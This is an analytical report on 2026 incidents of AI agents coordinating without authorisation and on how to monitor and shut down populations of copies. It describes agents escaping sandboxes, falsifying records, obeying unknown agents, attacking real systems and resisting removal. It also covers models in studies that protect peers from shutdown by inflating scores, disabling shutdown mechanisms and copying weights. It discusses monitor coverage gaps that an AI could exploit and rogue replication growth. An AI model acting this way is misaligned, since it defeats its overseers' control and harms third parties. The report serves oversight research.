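The other case began earlier but came to light later. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published an investigation of about 18,000 messages that agents had left on a handful of public wikis between 11 May and 22 June. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, by the technology company noze, describes their findings in detail. The messages are signed with more than 3,700 different names, but the number of agents may differ, because an agent can use several names or reuse another's.

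The agents had to search the web for answers to a series of questions about American statistics, with only seconds for each one. Each agent worked alone for less than an hour, and its instructions didn't mention any other agents. The sandboxes were supposed to let them read web pages but not change them. An oddity in some very old wiki software let the agents post messages anyway, mostly on a German site called DSEWiki, which people had edited only about twenty times in the past decade.

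An agent typically posted the questions it had received so far and asked anyone further along to add the next ones. Some agents noticed that their session would end when they gave the last answer, and told the others to post their results first. When the site's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would be deleted last. On 20 June, one agent posted a way around the sandbox's network limits, and fourteen minutes later another reported that it had worked. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) adds that agents discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators.

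noze explains the choice of DSEWiki as a focal point. This is plausible, but the agents had some help. Very few sites had the gap that let them write, so there were few places to choose from. And once the first messages were there, a later agent only had to find them.

The evidence here has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to that in the Hugging Face case. Von Arx and colleagues chose their own questions and published their data, but they saw only what the agents wrote in public, not their reasoning. They also don't know whether the task was part of training or of a test. They first identified the agents as OpenAI's from indirect signs. About half the names suggested a link to OpenAI, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, and 98.5% of the edits to DSEWiki came from Microsoft's cloud, which many other companies also use. OpenAI has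 since acknowledged the German case. A spokesperson said it was unrelated to the Hugging Face case, and the investigators also think different agents were involved.

The full extent of the activity is unclear. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported at least 14 sites that volunteers had linked to agents, but most of the finds were small, and nobody had traced most of the new sites to a particular company.

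### Collusion, habit or cheating

In both cases the agents colluded, if collusion means cooperation that the people responsible do not want. Their reasons are less clear, and the three main explanations lead to different predictions and remedies.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate collusion | Agents seek each other out even when they could succeed alone, and hide their contact from people | Stronger barriers, and records that agents can't alter |
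| A learned habit of cooperating | Agents help others without gaining from it, and follow instructions from agents they know nothing about | Training that teaches agents to distrust unverified requests |
| Ordinary test-gaming at scale | Contact is concentrated on impossible or very hard tasks, and increases with working time | Tasks with a solution, and credit for reporting that a task is broken |

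Many agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined anyway, and they put a lot of work into falsifying records, which is evidence of deliberate collusion. But they wrote their plans openly in their reasoning and on a board that any investigator could read, and they rarely considered how to avoid detection by people. A group that saw its operators as opponents would presumably have been more careful. The agents could have kept plans for avoiding detection out of their written reasoning, but that seems unlikely given how much else they wrote down.

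OpenAI favours habit as the explanation for the forbidden communication. It trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official messaging tool, and it believes that they carried this behaviour over to settings without the tool. In the records of one training run, it found that serious cases of unauthorised communication increased as training went on. Training may also have caused the behaviour more directly by rewarding agents for using a message board, since an earlier board was already in use when OpenAI trained the internal model in May and June.

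This explains why agents shared discoveries they had no use for, and why they obeyed agents they didn't know. In one exchange that OpenAI quotes, an agent had stopped because it doubted it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. The explanation would be stronger if models without multi-agent training turned out to ignore such messages in the same situation.

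Test-gaming best explains how the contact began. Willison traces all the trouble to the impossible tasks, and OpenAI's figures largely support this. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. Agents can also cheat without a secret channel. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a set of mathematical problems, some of them unsolved, along with a shared forum and private messages. Agents cheated even though the instructions explicitly forbade it.

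The wiki case shows that tasks don't have to be impossible for agents to look for shortcuts. As far as anyone knows, those questions had answers, but the agents had so little time that knowing the next question in advance helped. Test-gaming is a weaker explanation for why an agent would help others after giving up on its own score. Most likely, then, hard tasks led a few agents to look for shortcuts, and a habit of cooperation turned their notes into a group project. If so, removing the impossible tasks would prevent many such incidents, but agents that found a message board for some other reason might still join it.

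### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". On 20 July its staff blocked the test, shut off 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the internal model and the models derived from it, and it moved the weights to restricted storage.

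As part of its longer-term changes, OpenAI now requires high-risk code from a model to run in a stronger type of sandbox with two separate layers of network control. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share, which were the weak point in July.

Other changes are meant to make agents behave better if a barrier fails again. OpenAI is extending training that rewards an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents. These measures match the test-gaming and habit explanations fairly closely. The company paused some training while it improved security. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, was still on hold.

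OpenAI now also requires automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. It had such monitors in July but did not run them on this test. It estimates that the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well it would catch something new. OpenAI also found that the instructions and harness from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in a later version of the test. These protections benefit customers, but researchers often leave them out of research runs on purpose.

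OpenAI had several warnings, so better detection alone would not have been enough. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff correctly traced it to agents that were using a shared service to communicate during an ExploitGym run, but wrongly decided that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the first message board, and restarted the tests although the people in charge had not understood what the board meant. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have pushed staff towards pausing the run on 27 June.

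The changes do less to ensure that the public learns of such cases. OpenAI's reports of 26 August do not mention the wikis, although 33 internet addresses linked to the company had visited DSEWiki two months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that the omission renewed criticism of the company for setting the terms of the METR and Redwood review. OpenAI then promised a framework for disclosing similar events, according to Axios. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that this news, too, came from the affected organisation and not from OpenAI.

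## Monitoring many copies at once

Three investigators needed AI to help them read about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Large developers have far more to review. OpenAI's monitoring system checked tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A developer can study any one run closely but not all of them, and very few may matter.

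### Rare behaviour in large numbers

If a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one harmful run in 10,000 independent ones is 63%:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With 100,000 runs, at least one is practically certain, and the average is ten.

Testing can't easily rule out rare harmful behaviour. If a developer sees no harm in n runs, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To be that confident of a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 harm-free runs in conditions that match real use.

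Anthropic ran into this problem in July, when it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI disclosed its incident and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that 141,006 runs had unintended internet access, or about 47,000 for each case. But the rate depends heavily on the task. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a hacking challenge that UK AISI ran 122 times, with internet access allowed and the usual safeguards off. Agents acted against real targets in ten of those runs.

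The 63% figure assumes independent runs, but copies often behave alike. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 batches of 100, and all the copies in a batch do the same thing because they have the same task. The chance of any harm falls to about 1%, but any harm occurs in 100 runs at once. The average number of harmful runs is one in both cases. Operators of many copies should therefore expect long periods without harm and occasional incidents that involve many copies.

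### Ten thousand alarms for nine real cases

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 runs, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

Real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9

False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 42 weeks of full-time work. The false-alarm rate affects this workload far more than the share of bad runs caught. Catching every bad run would add just one real alarm, while cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would leave only 100 false alarms.

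Anthropic deals with this by adding a second automatic filter. It discards common kinds of false alarm and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 a week. As thezvi reads the company's results, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the reported cases it also discarded most of the real alarms. In the example, such a filter would leave about 54 false alarms and perhaps 4 real ones. People could read all 58, but they would miss the other 6 of the 10 bad runs. A model that keeps misbehaving will still get caught if the filter drops real alarms at random, but if it always drops the same kind, people may never see that kind.

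OpenAI's numbers look more reassuring. In those five months, its monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them triggered by the company's own tests, and none at the highest severity. It also flagged every case that employees had reported, but this is weak evidence that it misses little, because employees are most likely to report obvious cases.

### Harm that no single transcript shows

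Overseers can read every transcript perfectly and still miss a problem. Suppose a company requires a manager's signature for any payment above $10,000. Twenty copies of an AI system each handle one branch's bills, and each pays $9,000 to the same supplier. Every payment follows the rule and every transcript looks like ordinary office work, but the supplier has received $180,000 without a signature. The copies may have no bad intentions, since a dishonest supplier could have split its bill.

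If one agent had made all 20 payments, anyone who read its transcript would have a good chance of noticing. When separate copies make one payment each, each copy sees only its own payment, and a monitor that reads one transcript at a time sees only one payment in each. A barrier that stops copies from planning a fraud together also spreads the evidence of any fraud across 20 transcripts.

Weak evidence from separate transcripts can become strong when someone combines it. Suppose the initial odds of fraud are 1 to 100,000, and each transcript shows a payment that is twice as likely if there is fraud. One transcript raises the odds to only 1 to 50,000. Twenty independent ones multiply the initial odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes fraud roughly ten times as likely as not. But copies share habits, so 20 of them may do the same odd thing for the same innocent reason, and their transcripts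 together would then be little stronger evidence than one.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now describe this problem in their customer policies. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also mentions people who coordinate across accounts. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic has also seen attackers use a customer's stolen credentials against that customer, and caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time.

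### Records that agents can't change

An operator needs complete records of runs to compare them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assessed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to make agents easier to follow. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) pointed out that developers can build agents to record everything they do, which is hard to do with human employees, but that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

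Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want a log that covers prompts, tool calls and the state of the agent's environment, and that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. For this to work, the harness rather than the agent has to write the log and store it on a machine the agent can't reach.

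Such a log protects entries from later changes but doesn't ensure that they were true when written. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running list of misbehaviour by agents, includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The false entries in the Hugging Face transcripts are a reason not to rely on that conclusion. A separate record of the commands that actually ran would make such entries easier to detect.

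Monitoring can also fail simply because no one turned on logging. Anthropic was not logging one employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted many other jobs, and Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. The company believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. Anthropic says it is aiming for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development centrally and AI systems search the logs for problems. In August, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

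### Which agent started which

Comparing runs brings back the problem of false alarms in a worse form. A million runs make about 500 billion pairs:

1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 500,000,000,000

If a program compares every pair among a million runs and wrongly flags one pair in a million, it will raise about 500,000 false alarms. A lineage record, which lists the agent or person that started each run, can reduce the number of pairs to check. Suppose the runs fall into 50,000 families of 20, each started by one main agent. Each family contains 190 pairs, so a program that compares only runs in the same family checks 9.5 million pairs and raises about ten false alarms. The record is easy to keep, because the harness that starts a sub-agent already has the ID of the agent that requested it.

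But the program will now miss any plan that involves agents from different families. In July, one organiser sent hundreds of assignments to agents that it had not started, and a lineage record would have shown them as unrelated to it. The operator therefore also needs to record messages and shared files, which show who influenced whom. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents are hard to follow over time because someone may copy them or delete and restart them, and they can act through other agents.

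Lineage records work best for copies that a developer launches, and nearly as well for permitted sub-agents if every harness keeps the records. When a copy is made without permission, the original's log may show the copying, but the new copy runs on someone else's machine and sends no records to anyone. After that, only the machine's owner or a network operator can notice it.

### Signals from the whole population

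An operator can learn a lot without reading any transcripts. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking how fast agents create new agents, how often they interact, and whether one group is gathering an unusual share of the computing power. An operator could also map all contacts between agents and look for a tight cluster that keeps growing. The exact alarm thresholds should stay secret, because agents that knew them might learn to stay just below them.

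Such signals are useful only if people understand them. OpenAI's staff had one in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and let the test continue.

The interest in whole populations comes from the DeepMind paper's patchwork AGI hypothesis. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. The hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents with different skills, even though no single agent has it. If so, a developer could test every agent, find each one harmless and still miss what the group can do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Copies of one model have less varied skills than the agents in such a network, although different tools and instructions can make them specialists.

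Tomašev and colleagues are fairly hopeful about the gap. They argue that a population of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because agents interact in the open while a single system's reasoning is hidden. This is true of interactions that pass through channels the operator records, but in both of the 2026 cases agents made their own channels. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their proposed measures don't yet exist in practice, so their argument is still mostly about what a well-designed system could do.

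### What people and AI monitors can cover

Random human review works well for measuring common problems but is unlikely to find rare ones. If a fault affects 5% of runs, a person who reads 50 random transcripts has a 92% chance of seeing it. If it affects 10 runs in a million, the chance is 0.05%. Random review is still worth doing because it can reveal mistakes that the automatic monitors never flag. The 50 or so cases that Anthropic's researchers read each week don't serve this purpose, since the monitors select them.

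People also misjudge the alarms they do receive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. This mistake is understandable for anyone used to false alarms.

AI monitors do most of the reading. The table shows how much of Anthropic's internal traffic they covered in mid-July, for most of its staff. One of the two monitors reads only what the agent wrote, and the other also reads the prompt.

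| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Opus 4.6, output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, output only | 5% |
| Actions with a possible impact, from the most common coding harnesses | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | 0.2% |
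| All traffic | Opus 4.8, prompt and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. At a review rate of 0.2%, an agent could do something harmful about 350 times before there was a 50% chance that the monitor had read any of those cases. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI system that understands its situation well could in principle predict some of the gaps. thezvi objects to the company skipping steps in which an agent uses no tools, and argues that every output should have at least a small random chance of review.

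Since then, Anthropic has extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its leading models as agents. High-risk tests now also have a monitor that can block an action, end the run and alert a person. Anthropic had been checking most tests only by sampling transcripts afterwards, and OpenAI had not run its existing monitors on ExploitGym. Both companies had left some test runs unmonitored, which a more accurate monitor would not have fixed.

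Most of these monitors are models related to the agents they watch. A monitor built on the same model as the agent is weaker because it shares the agent's blind spots and may adopt its point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it read the Hugging Face transcripts. If a model had goals of its own, its copy would probably have them too, and might choose not to report a problem.

Using one monitor for a whole population adds another risk. Suppose again that there are 10 bad runs and the monitor catches 90% of bad runs on average. If the 10 are of unrelated kinds, it will almost certainly catch at least one. If they are all of one kind, which the monitor either recognises or doesn't, there is a 10% chance that it will miss them all.

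Using a strong, closely related model can still be reasonable, because a weaker one may not understand what a very capable agent is doing. A developer can also add a monitor from another company and use ordinary programs for some of the monitoring. In the example of the 20 payments, a program that adds up what each supplier receives would find the problem.

### Who keeps the logs

Cross-run analysis needs stored conversations, and many customers don't want an AI company to store theirs. Some businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept nothing. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required these businesses to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models.

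The objection is serious. Law firms, banks and drug companies handle information that only certain people may legally see. A central store of this information would also attract thieves, and a company that could read the work of thousands of others would have some power over them. The 2024 paper *Visibility into AI Agents* discussed loss of privacy and concentration of power as drawbacks of its proposals.

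Anthropic first responded by restricting access to stored conversations. By default, none of its staff can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that its automatic systems flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Most data is deleted after 30 days, which would make a campaign spread over several months harder to detect.

Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept, and both companies have since designed systems that leave the data with the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud account, where Anthropic's software scans them for patterns over time and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn and let eligible customers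 use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention until then. OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also searches for patterns across interactions. OpenAI learns what type of activity triggered a warning and how severe it was, but its staff can't see the conversations unless the customer shares them.

These designs answer much of the privacy objection, but they somewhat weaken oversight. If Anthropic's warnings go to the customer, the person who reads them may work for the company that is misusing the model. OpenAI receives enough information to act on a warning, but without the conversation it will have more trouble telling a real case from a false alarm. Separate storage can also scatter evidence, as barriers between copies do. If the 20 payments came from 20 different companies, each would hold one harmless-looking record, and neither announcement explains how the system would connect those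 records.

Control of the monitoring system is a concern even when the data is safe. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a group of AI agents, could take over the central controls and switch them off or turn them against others. They recommend several independent overseers with the authority to investigate. A pilot that began in February 2026 was a small start. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies monitored those models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

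## Shutting down a population of copies

Detecting a problem with copies is useful only if someone can stop them. If the copies run on the developer's machines, the developer can stop them all, though this may also interrupt its customers' work. If the weights run on machines that nobody has listed, nobody can stop every copy at once, and people have to find and remove copies faster than new ones appear.

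### Switches on the developer's machines

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents in its data centres and learns that some of them are attacking another company. The developer has four main ways to shut agents down.

| Switch | What it stops | What may carry on | What it breaks for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | Every instance on that service | Ordinary programs that agents have already started | All conversations and unfinished jobs, including harmless ones |
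| Revoke credentials | Use of the accounts those credentials open | The agents themselves | Any other program that relies on the same credentials |
| Cut network access | Contact with outside machines | Work inside the sandbox | Web searches, downloads and anything else that needs a connection |
| Withdraw the model | All use of that model on the developer's service | Published or stolen weights elsewhere | Products built on the model, because a replacement may behave differently |

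Stopping the whole service can still leave behind programs that run without the model, such as a small one that an agent wrote and scheduled to run every hour.

Stopping only some agents harms fewer users, but the developer has to know which ones to stop. A sudden stop can also do damage. If an agent stops after paying a bill but before recording the payment, somebody may pay the bill twice. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for contracts that govern AI agents, recommends narrowing an agent's permissions, with notice periods agreed in advance, where a full stop would cause large losses. This suits an agent that makes poor purchases, but not one that is breaking into a hospital's computers. Under the same proposal, revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, so nobody has to cancel each sub-agent's credentials separately. This works only if services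 check that credentials are still valid before accepting them.

Revoking an agent's access can also leave it a way back in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes between ending an agent's session and removing its identity. Revoking access alone may leave the agent registered and trusted by other systems. In a similar case at OpenAI in July, agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. After blocking the test, OpenAI took up to five more days to stop all use of its internal model, which had no outside customers. Withdrawing a popular public model would presumably be a harder decision.

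*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. A developer's switches meet this standard only while agents have no administrator rights over them, and OpenAI's agents had created administrator accounts. The paper also describes a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. That could give an automatic switch time to stop a single agent before it did harm.

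### Growth against removal

None of these switches reaches a copy that runs on someone else's machine. If the copy is there with permission, the user can still stop it. If copies have spread without permission, the power to remove them is divided among the owners of hijacked machines, cloud companies and internet providers. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that no party could enforce a shutdown across such a population.

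Simple arithmetic shows what the defenders would need to achieve. Suppose the copies double every three days when nobody interferes. They then grow by a factor of 1.26 a day, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 ≈ 2. If defenders remove a share r of the copies each day, then:

copies tomorrow = copies today × 1.26 × (1 − r)

The population holds steady when the two factors cancel out:

r = 1 − 1 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 0.21

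Defenders therefore have to remove more than about 21% of the copies every day to shrink the population. The table shows what happens to 100 copies at different removal rates.

| Share removed each day | What happens to 100 copies |
|---|---|
| 0% | They double every 3 days |
| 15% | They double about every 10 days |
| 21% | They stay roughly level |
| 25% | They fall below one after about 81 days |
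| 50% | They fall below one after about 10 days |

If a team removes 15% of the copies a day, the population still grows, because that is below the break-even rate. The team may look successful because it takes down more machines every week. Raising the daily removal rate from 25% to 50% cuts the clean-up time to an eighth, because 25% is only just above break-even.

Delay prolongs a shutdown for the same reason. If defenders start ten days late, which was the median time companies took to detect an intrusion in the Mandiant figures, they face ten times as many copies. If they remove 25% of the copies each day, they need another 41 days to bring the population back to its size before the delay, or about four days of work for each day of delay.

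Even a weak defence can end an outbreak by chance if it catches the outbreak while there are very few copies. If copying and removal happen at random times, a single copy facing 15% removal has about a 70% chance of dying out, along with all its descendants. For ten copies, the chance that all their lines die out is about 3%.

The three-day doubling time is an assumption, because nobody has measured the rate on the open internet. If copies doubled every day, the daily break-even rate would be 50%, and if they doubled every week, it would be about 9%. The worm that Guan and colleagues built reached about 20 machines in a week. If it began on one, it doubled at least every 1.6 days or so, which would put the break-even rate at about 35%. However, it faced weak machines and no active defender. Air and colleagues found that a single copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If a population kept doubling every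 hour, defenders would have to remove half of it every hour, but the search for suitable machines would slow its growth long before that.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

A real population would run out of machines. Once copies occupy half of the machines they can use, about half of their attempts to spread reach machines that already have a copy. Growth then slows to roughly half its original rate, and the break-even removal rate falls from 21% to about 11%. This helps defenders only after the copies have taken a great many machines.

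Patching a machine helps more than only removing the copy on it, because an unpatched machine can be infected again the next day. A patched machine stays protected until someone finds a new flaw. But publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, and the worm of Guan and colleagues took advantage of this.

Dormant copies send no traffic and use no GPU time, so most detection methods miss them. If one starts up after the defenders have stopped searching, it can become 100 copies in 20 days. An owner who wipes an infected machine and restores last week's backup may also restore the copy, and snapshot tests by Air and colleagues showed that a saved copy can resume its work.

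The removal rate would probably not stay constant either. Defenders find the careless copies first, leaving those on neglected machines or in countries that don't cooperate. The 81 days in the table are therefore a best guess at when the active copies would run out if the rate held steady, and defenders would have to keep looking after that.

### How barriers change a shutdown

Barriers between copies slow the spread, because the copies can't share stolen passwords or lists of vulnerable machines. But they also make the copies harder to trace. Suppose that without barriers the copies double every three days, and that defenders find 5% of them each day by searching. If every captured copy holds the addresses of four others, few of these addresses overlap, and the defenders can act on all of them at once, they remove about 25% of the copies a day and the population shrinks. If the copies hold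 no addresses, the defenders remove only 5% a day, and the population shrinks only if isolation has lengthened the doubling time to more than about thirteen and a half days.

The copies would have difficulty isolating themselves completely. A parent has to know the address of a new machine while installing a copy there. It can delete its own record afterwards, but the internet provider or cloud company may have kept one.

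A barrier also blocks any order to stop. The emergency message at Xerox worked because every segment of the worm was listening for it. Machines infected by Emotet, a large botnet, likewise took messages from its control servers. In 2021, police seized those servers and used them to send an update that removed the malicious software. A new version of Emotet appeared that November, but the update had cleaned the machines infected earlier. This method would not work on copies that take no messages.

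Someone other than the developer may misuse a channel for stop orders. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. A stop order therefore needs a digital signature or some other proof of who sent it. On a developer's own machines, the order should also go to the harness or the hardware rather than from one copy to the next, so that the developer can stop all the copies while keeping strict barriers between them.

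### Rogue replication and its critics

METR named this danger "rogue replication" in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, METR's analysis treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The earlier work by Kinniment and colleagues had defined the ability but had not claimed it was one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

In May 2024, before METR's analysis appeared, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, then at a French AI safety centre, published the essay *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. Ségerie argued that if a GPU costs $1 an hour and a copy can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for a second copy, and growth becomes exponential. Shutting down every cloud provider would not end the process, because people could download the model again or a copy could lie dormant on a home computer. Ségerie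 expected early versions to be crude enough to stop. For a system that could also hide and resist shutdown, Ségerie's personal guess was a 60% chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control.

A critic replied that such systems would operate on the fringes of society and constantly fight off attempts to remove them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories while using far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would also have to fool the police. The critic accepted that a superintelligence could do all this, but was much more worried about AI systems that people deploy on sensitive work.

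The two sides are partly answering different questions. The critic's points are strong reasons to doubt that a rogue population would overtake the laboratories, but a population too weak to do so can still be very hard to eliminate, as many criminal networks are.

Later results have strengthened parts of both arguments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put GPT-5 well below the threshold for autonomous replication. The model could complete software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50% success rate, while the estimated threshold was tasks that take weeks. Air and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled roughly every four months. If that pace held from August 2025 to December 2026, the length would have doubled four times:

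2 hours 17 minutes × 16 ≈ 37 hours

That is about one working week. The projection is crude, but it puts the gap below the threshold at much less than it was in 2025. Air and colleagues' chain of copies and Anthropic's work on small devices also make it less likely that a replicator would need to earn money.

However, hijacked television boxes, the hardest machines to clear, have so little computing power that copies running on them would struggle to compete with a laboratory. In both 2026 cases, a developer had launched the agents that caused trouble, which is the scenario that worried the critic more.

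### What botnet takedowns achieved

The closest precedent for removing AI copies from other people's machines is the takedown of botnets, which has a mixed record. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) reviews research that found most takedowns had little effect after six weeks. If a takedown misses part of the network and the police don't catch the operators, the operators can rebuild it and make it more resilient. In the growth model, a single surviving copy would have about 16,000 descendants after six weeks.

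More detailed evidence comes from booters, websites that sell attacks that knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 of their web addresses. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found an immediate effect on attack traffic, but at least one booter soon returned under a new address, and the total number of booter addresses rose over the study period. A later international campaign seized 62 addresses in two waves, four months apart, made more arrests and set up fake booter sites to attract customers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) still judged the overall effects limited, although the revived sites attracted far less traffic than before.

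A booter, a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, should be easier to suppress than a population of AI copies because it needs a public address where customers can find it. The way internet providers remove infections from customers' computers may be a better model for shutting down copies. Dutch providers worked together to do this through a project called AbuseHUB. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) found their networks consistently among the cleanest of 60 countries, and cleaner than most networks in other countries with similar, mature programmes. The ranking doesn't show how much AbuseHUB contributed, but it suggests that steady, routine work by internet providers can keep infections low.

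Unlike a botnet, a population of AI copies that acts on its own has no operator to arrest, so the threat of prison, which makes some botnet takedowns last, has no effect. But each self-sufficient copy needs a machine that can run a model, and fewer machines can do that than can run an ordinary bot.

### Extreme measures

Ordinary removal might fail against a rogue AI that threatened a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three drastic responses. A government could set off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, shut down the global internet, or use specialised "tool AI" against the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports the conclusion that none is reliable and that all carry great uncertainty and a risk of catastrophic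 side effects.

An internet shutdown would stop the copies from spreading to new machines, but a copy with its own weights could keep running, and the defenders would lose the network they need to find it. The copies could start spreading again as soon as the connection returned. Tool AI looks more useful on a smaller scale, for example to find and repair vulnerable machines before an outbreak.

Governments might also lose time working out what they are facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. They learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled, proliferating AI agents were behind it. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. If the copies doubled every three days, their number would grow about fivefold in that week.

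### Models that protect other models

A developer might ask AI agents to help with a shutdown, for instance by judging which other agents have failed or deleting their files. Some models have resisted their own shutdown in experiments, but Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the evidence comes from narrow tests and that clearer instructions removed much of the resistance. Whether a model will help shut down another is a separate question.

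Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether eight models would protect another model from shutdown. In each scenario, an agent at a fictional company had a routine task that, done properly, would lead to the other model's shutdown. For example, it had to score 20 of the other model's answers, which were bad enough to fail, or clear files from a server that held the other model's weights. Nobody told the agent to protect the other model. It learned only how well the two had worked together, either from a company file or from its own stored memory.

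*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all eight models tested sometimes protected another model. They inflated scores, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied the other model's weights to another server, or behaved well only when they believed someone was watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer present and 1% without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical.

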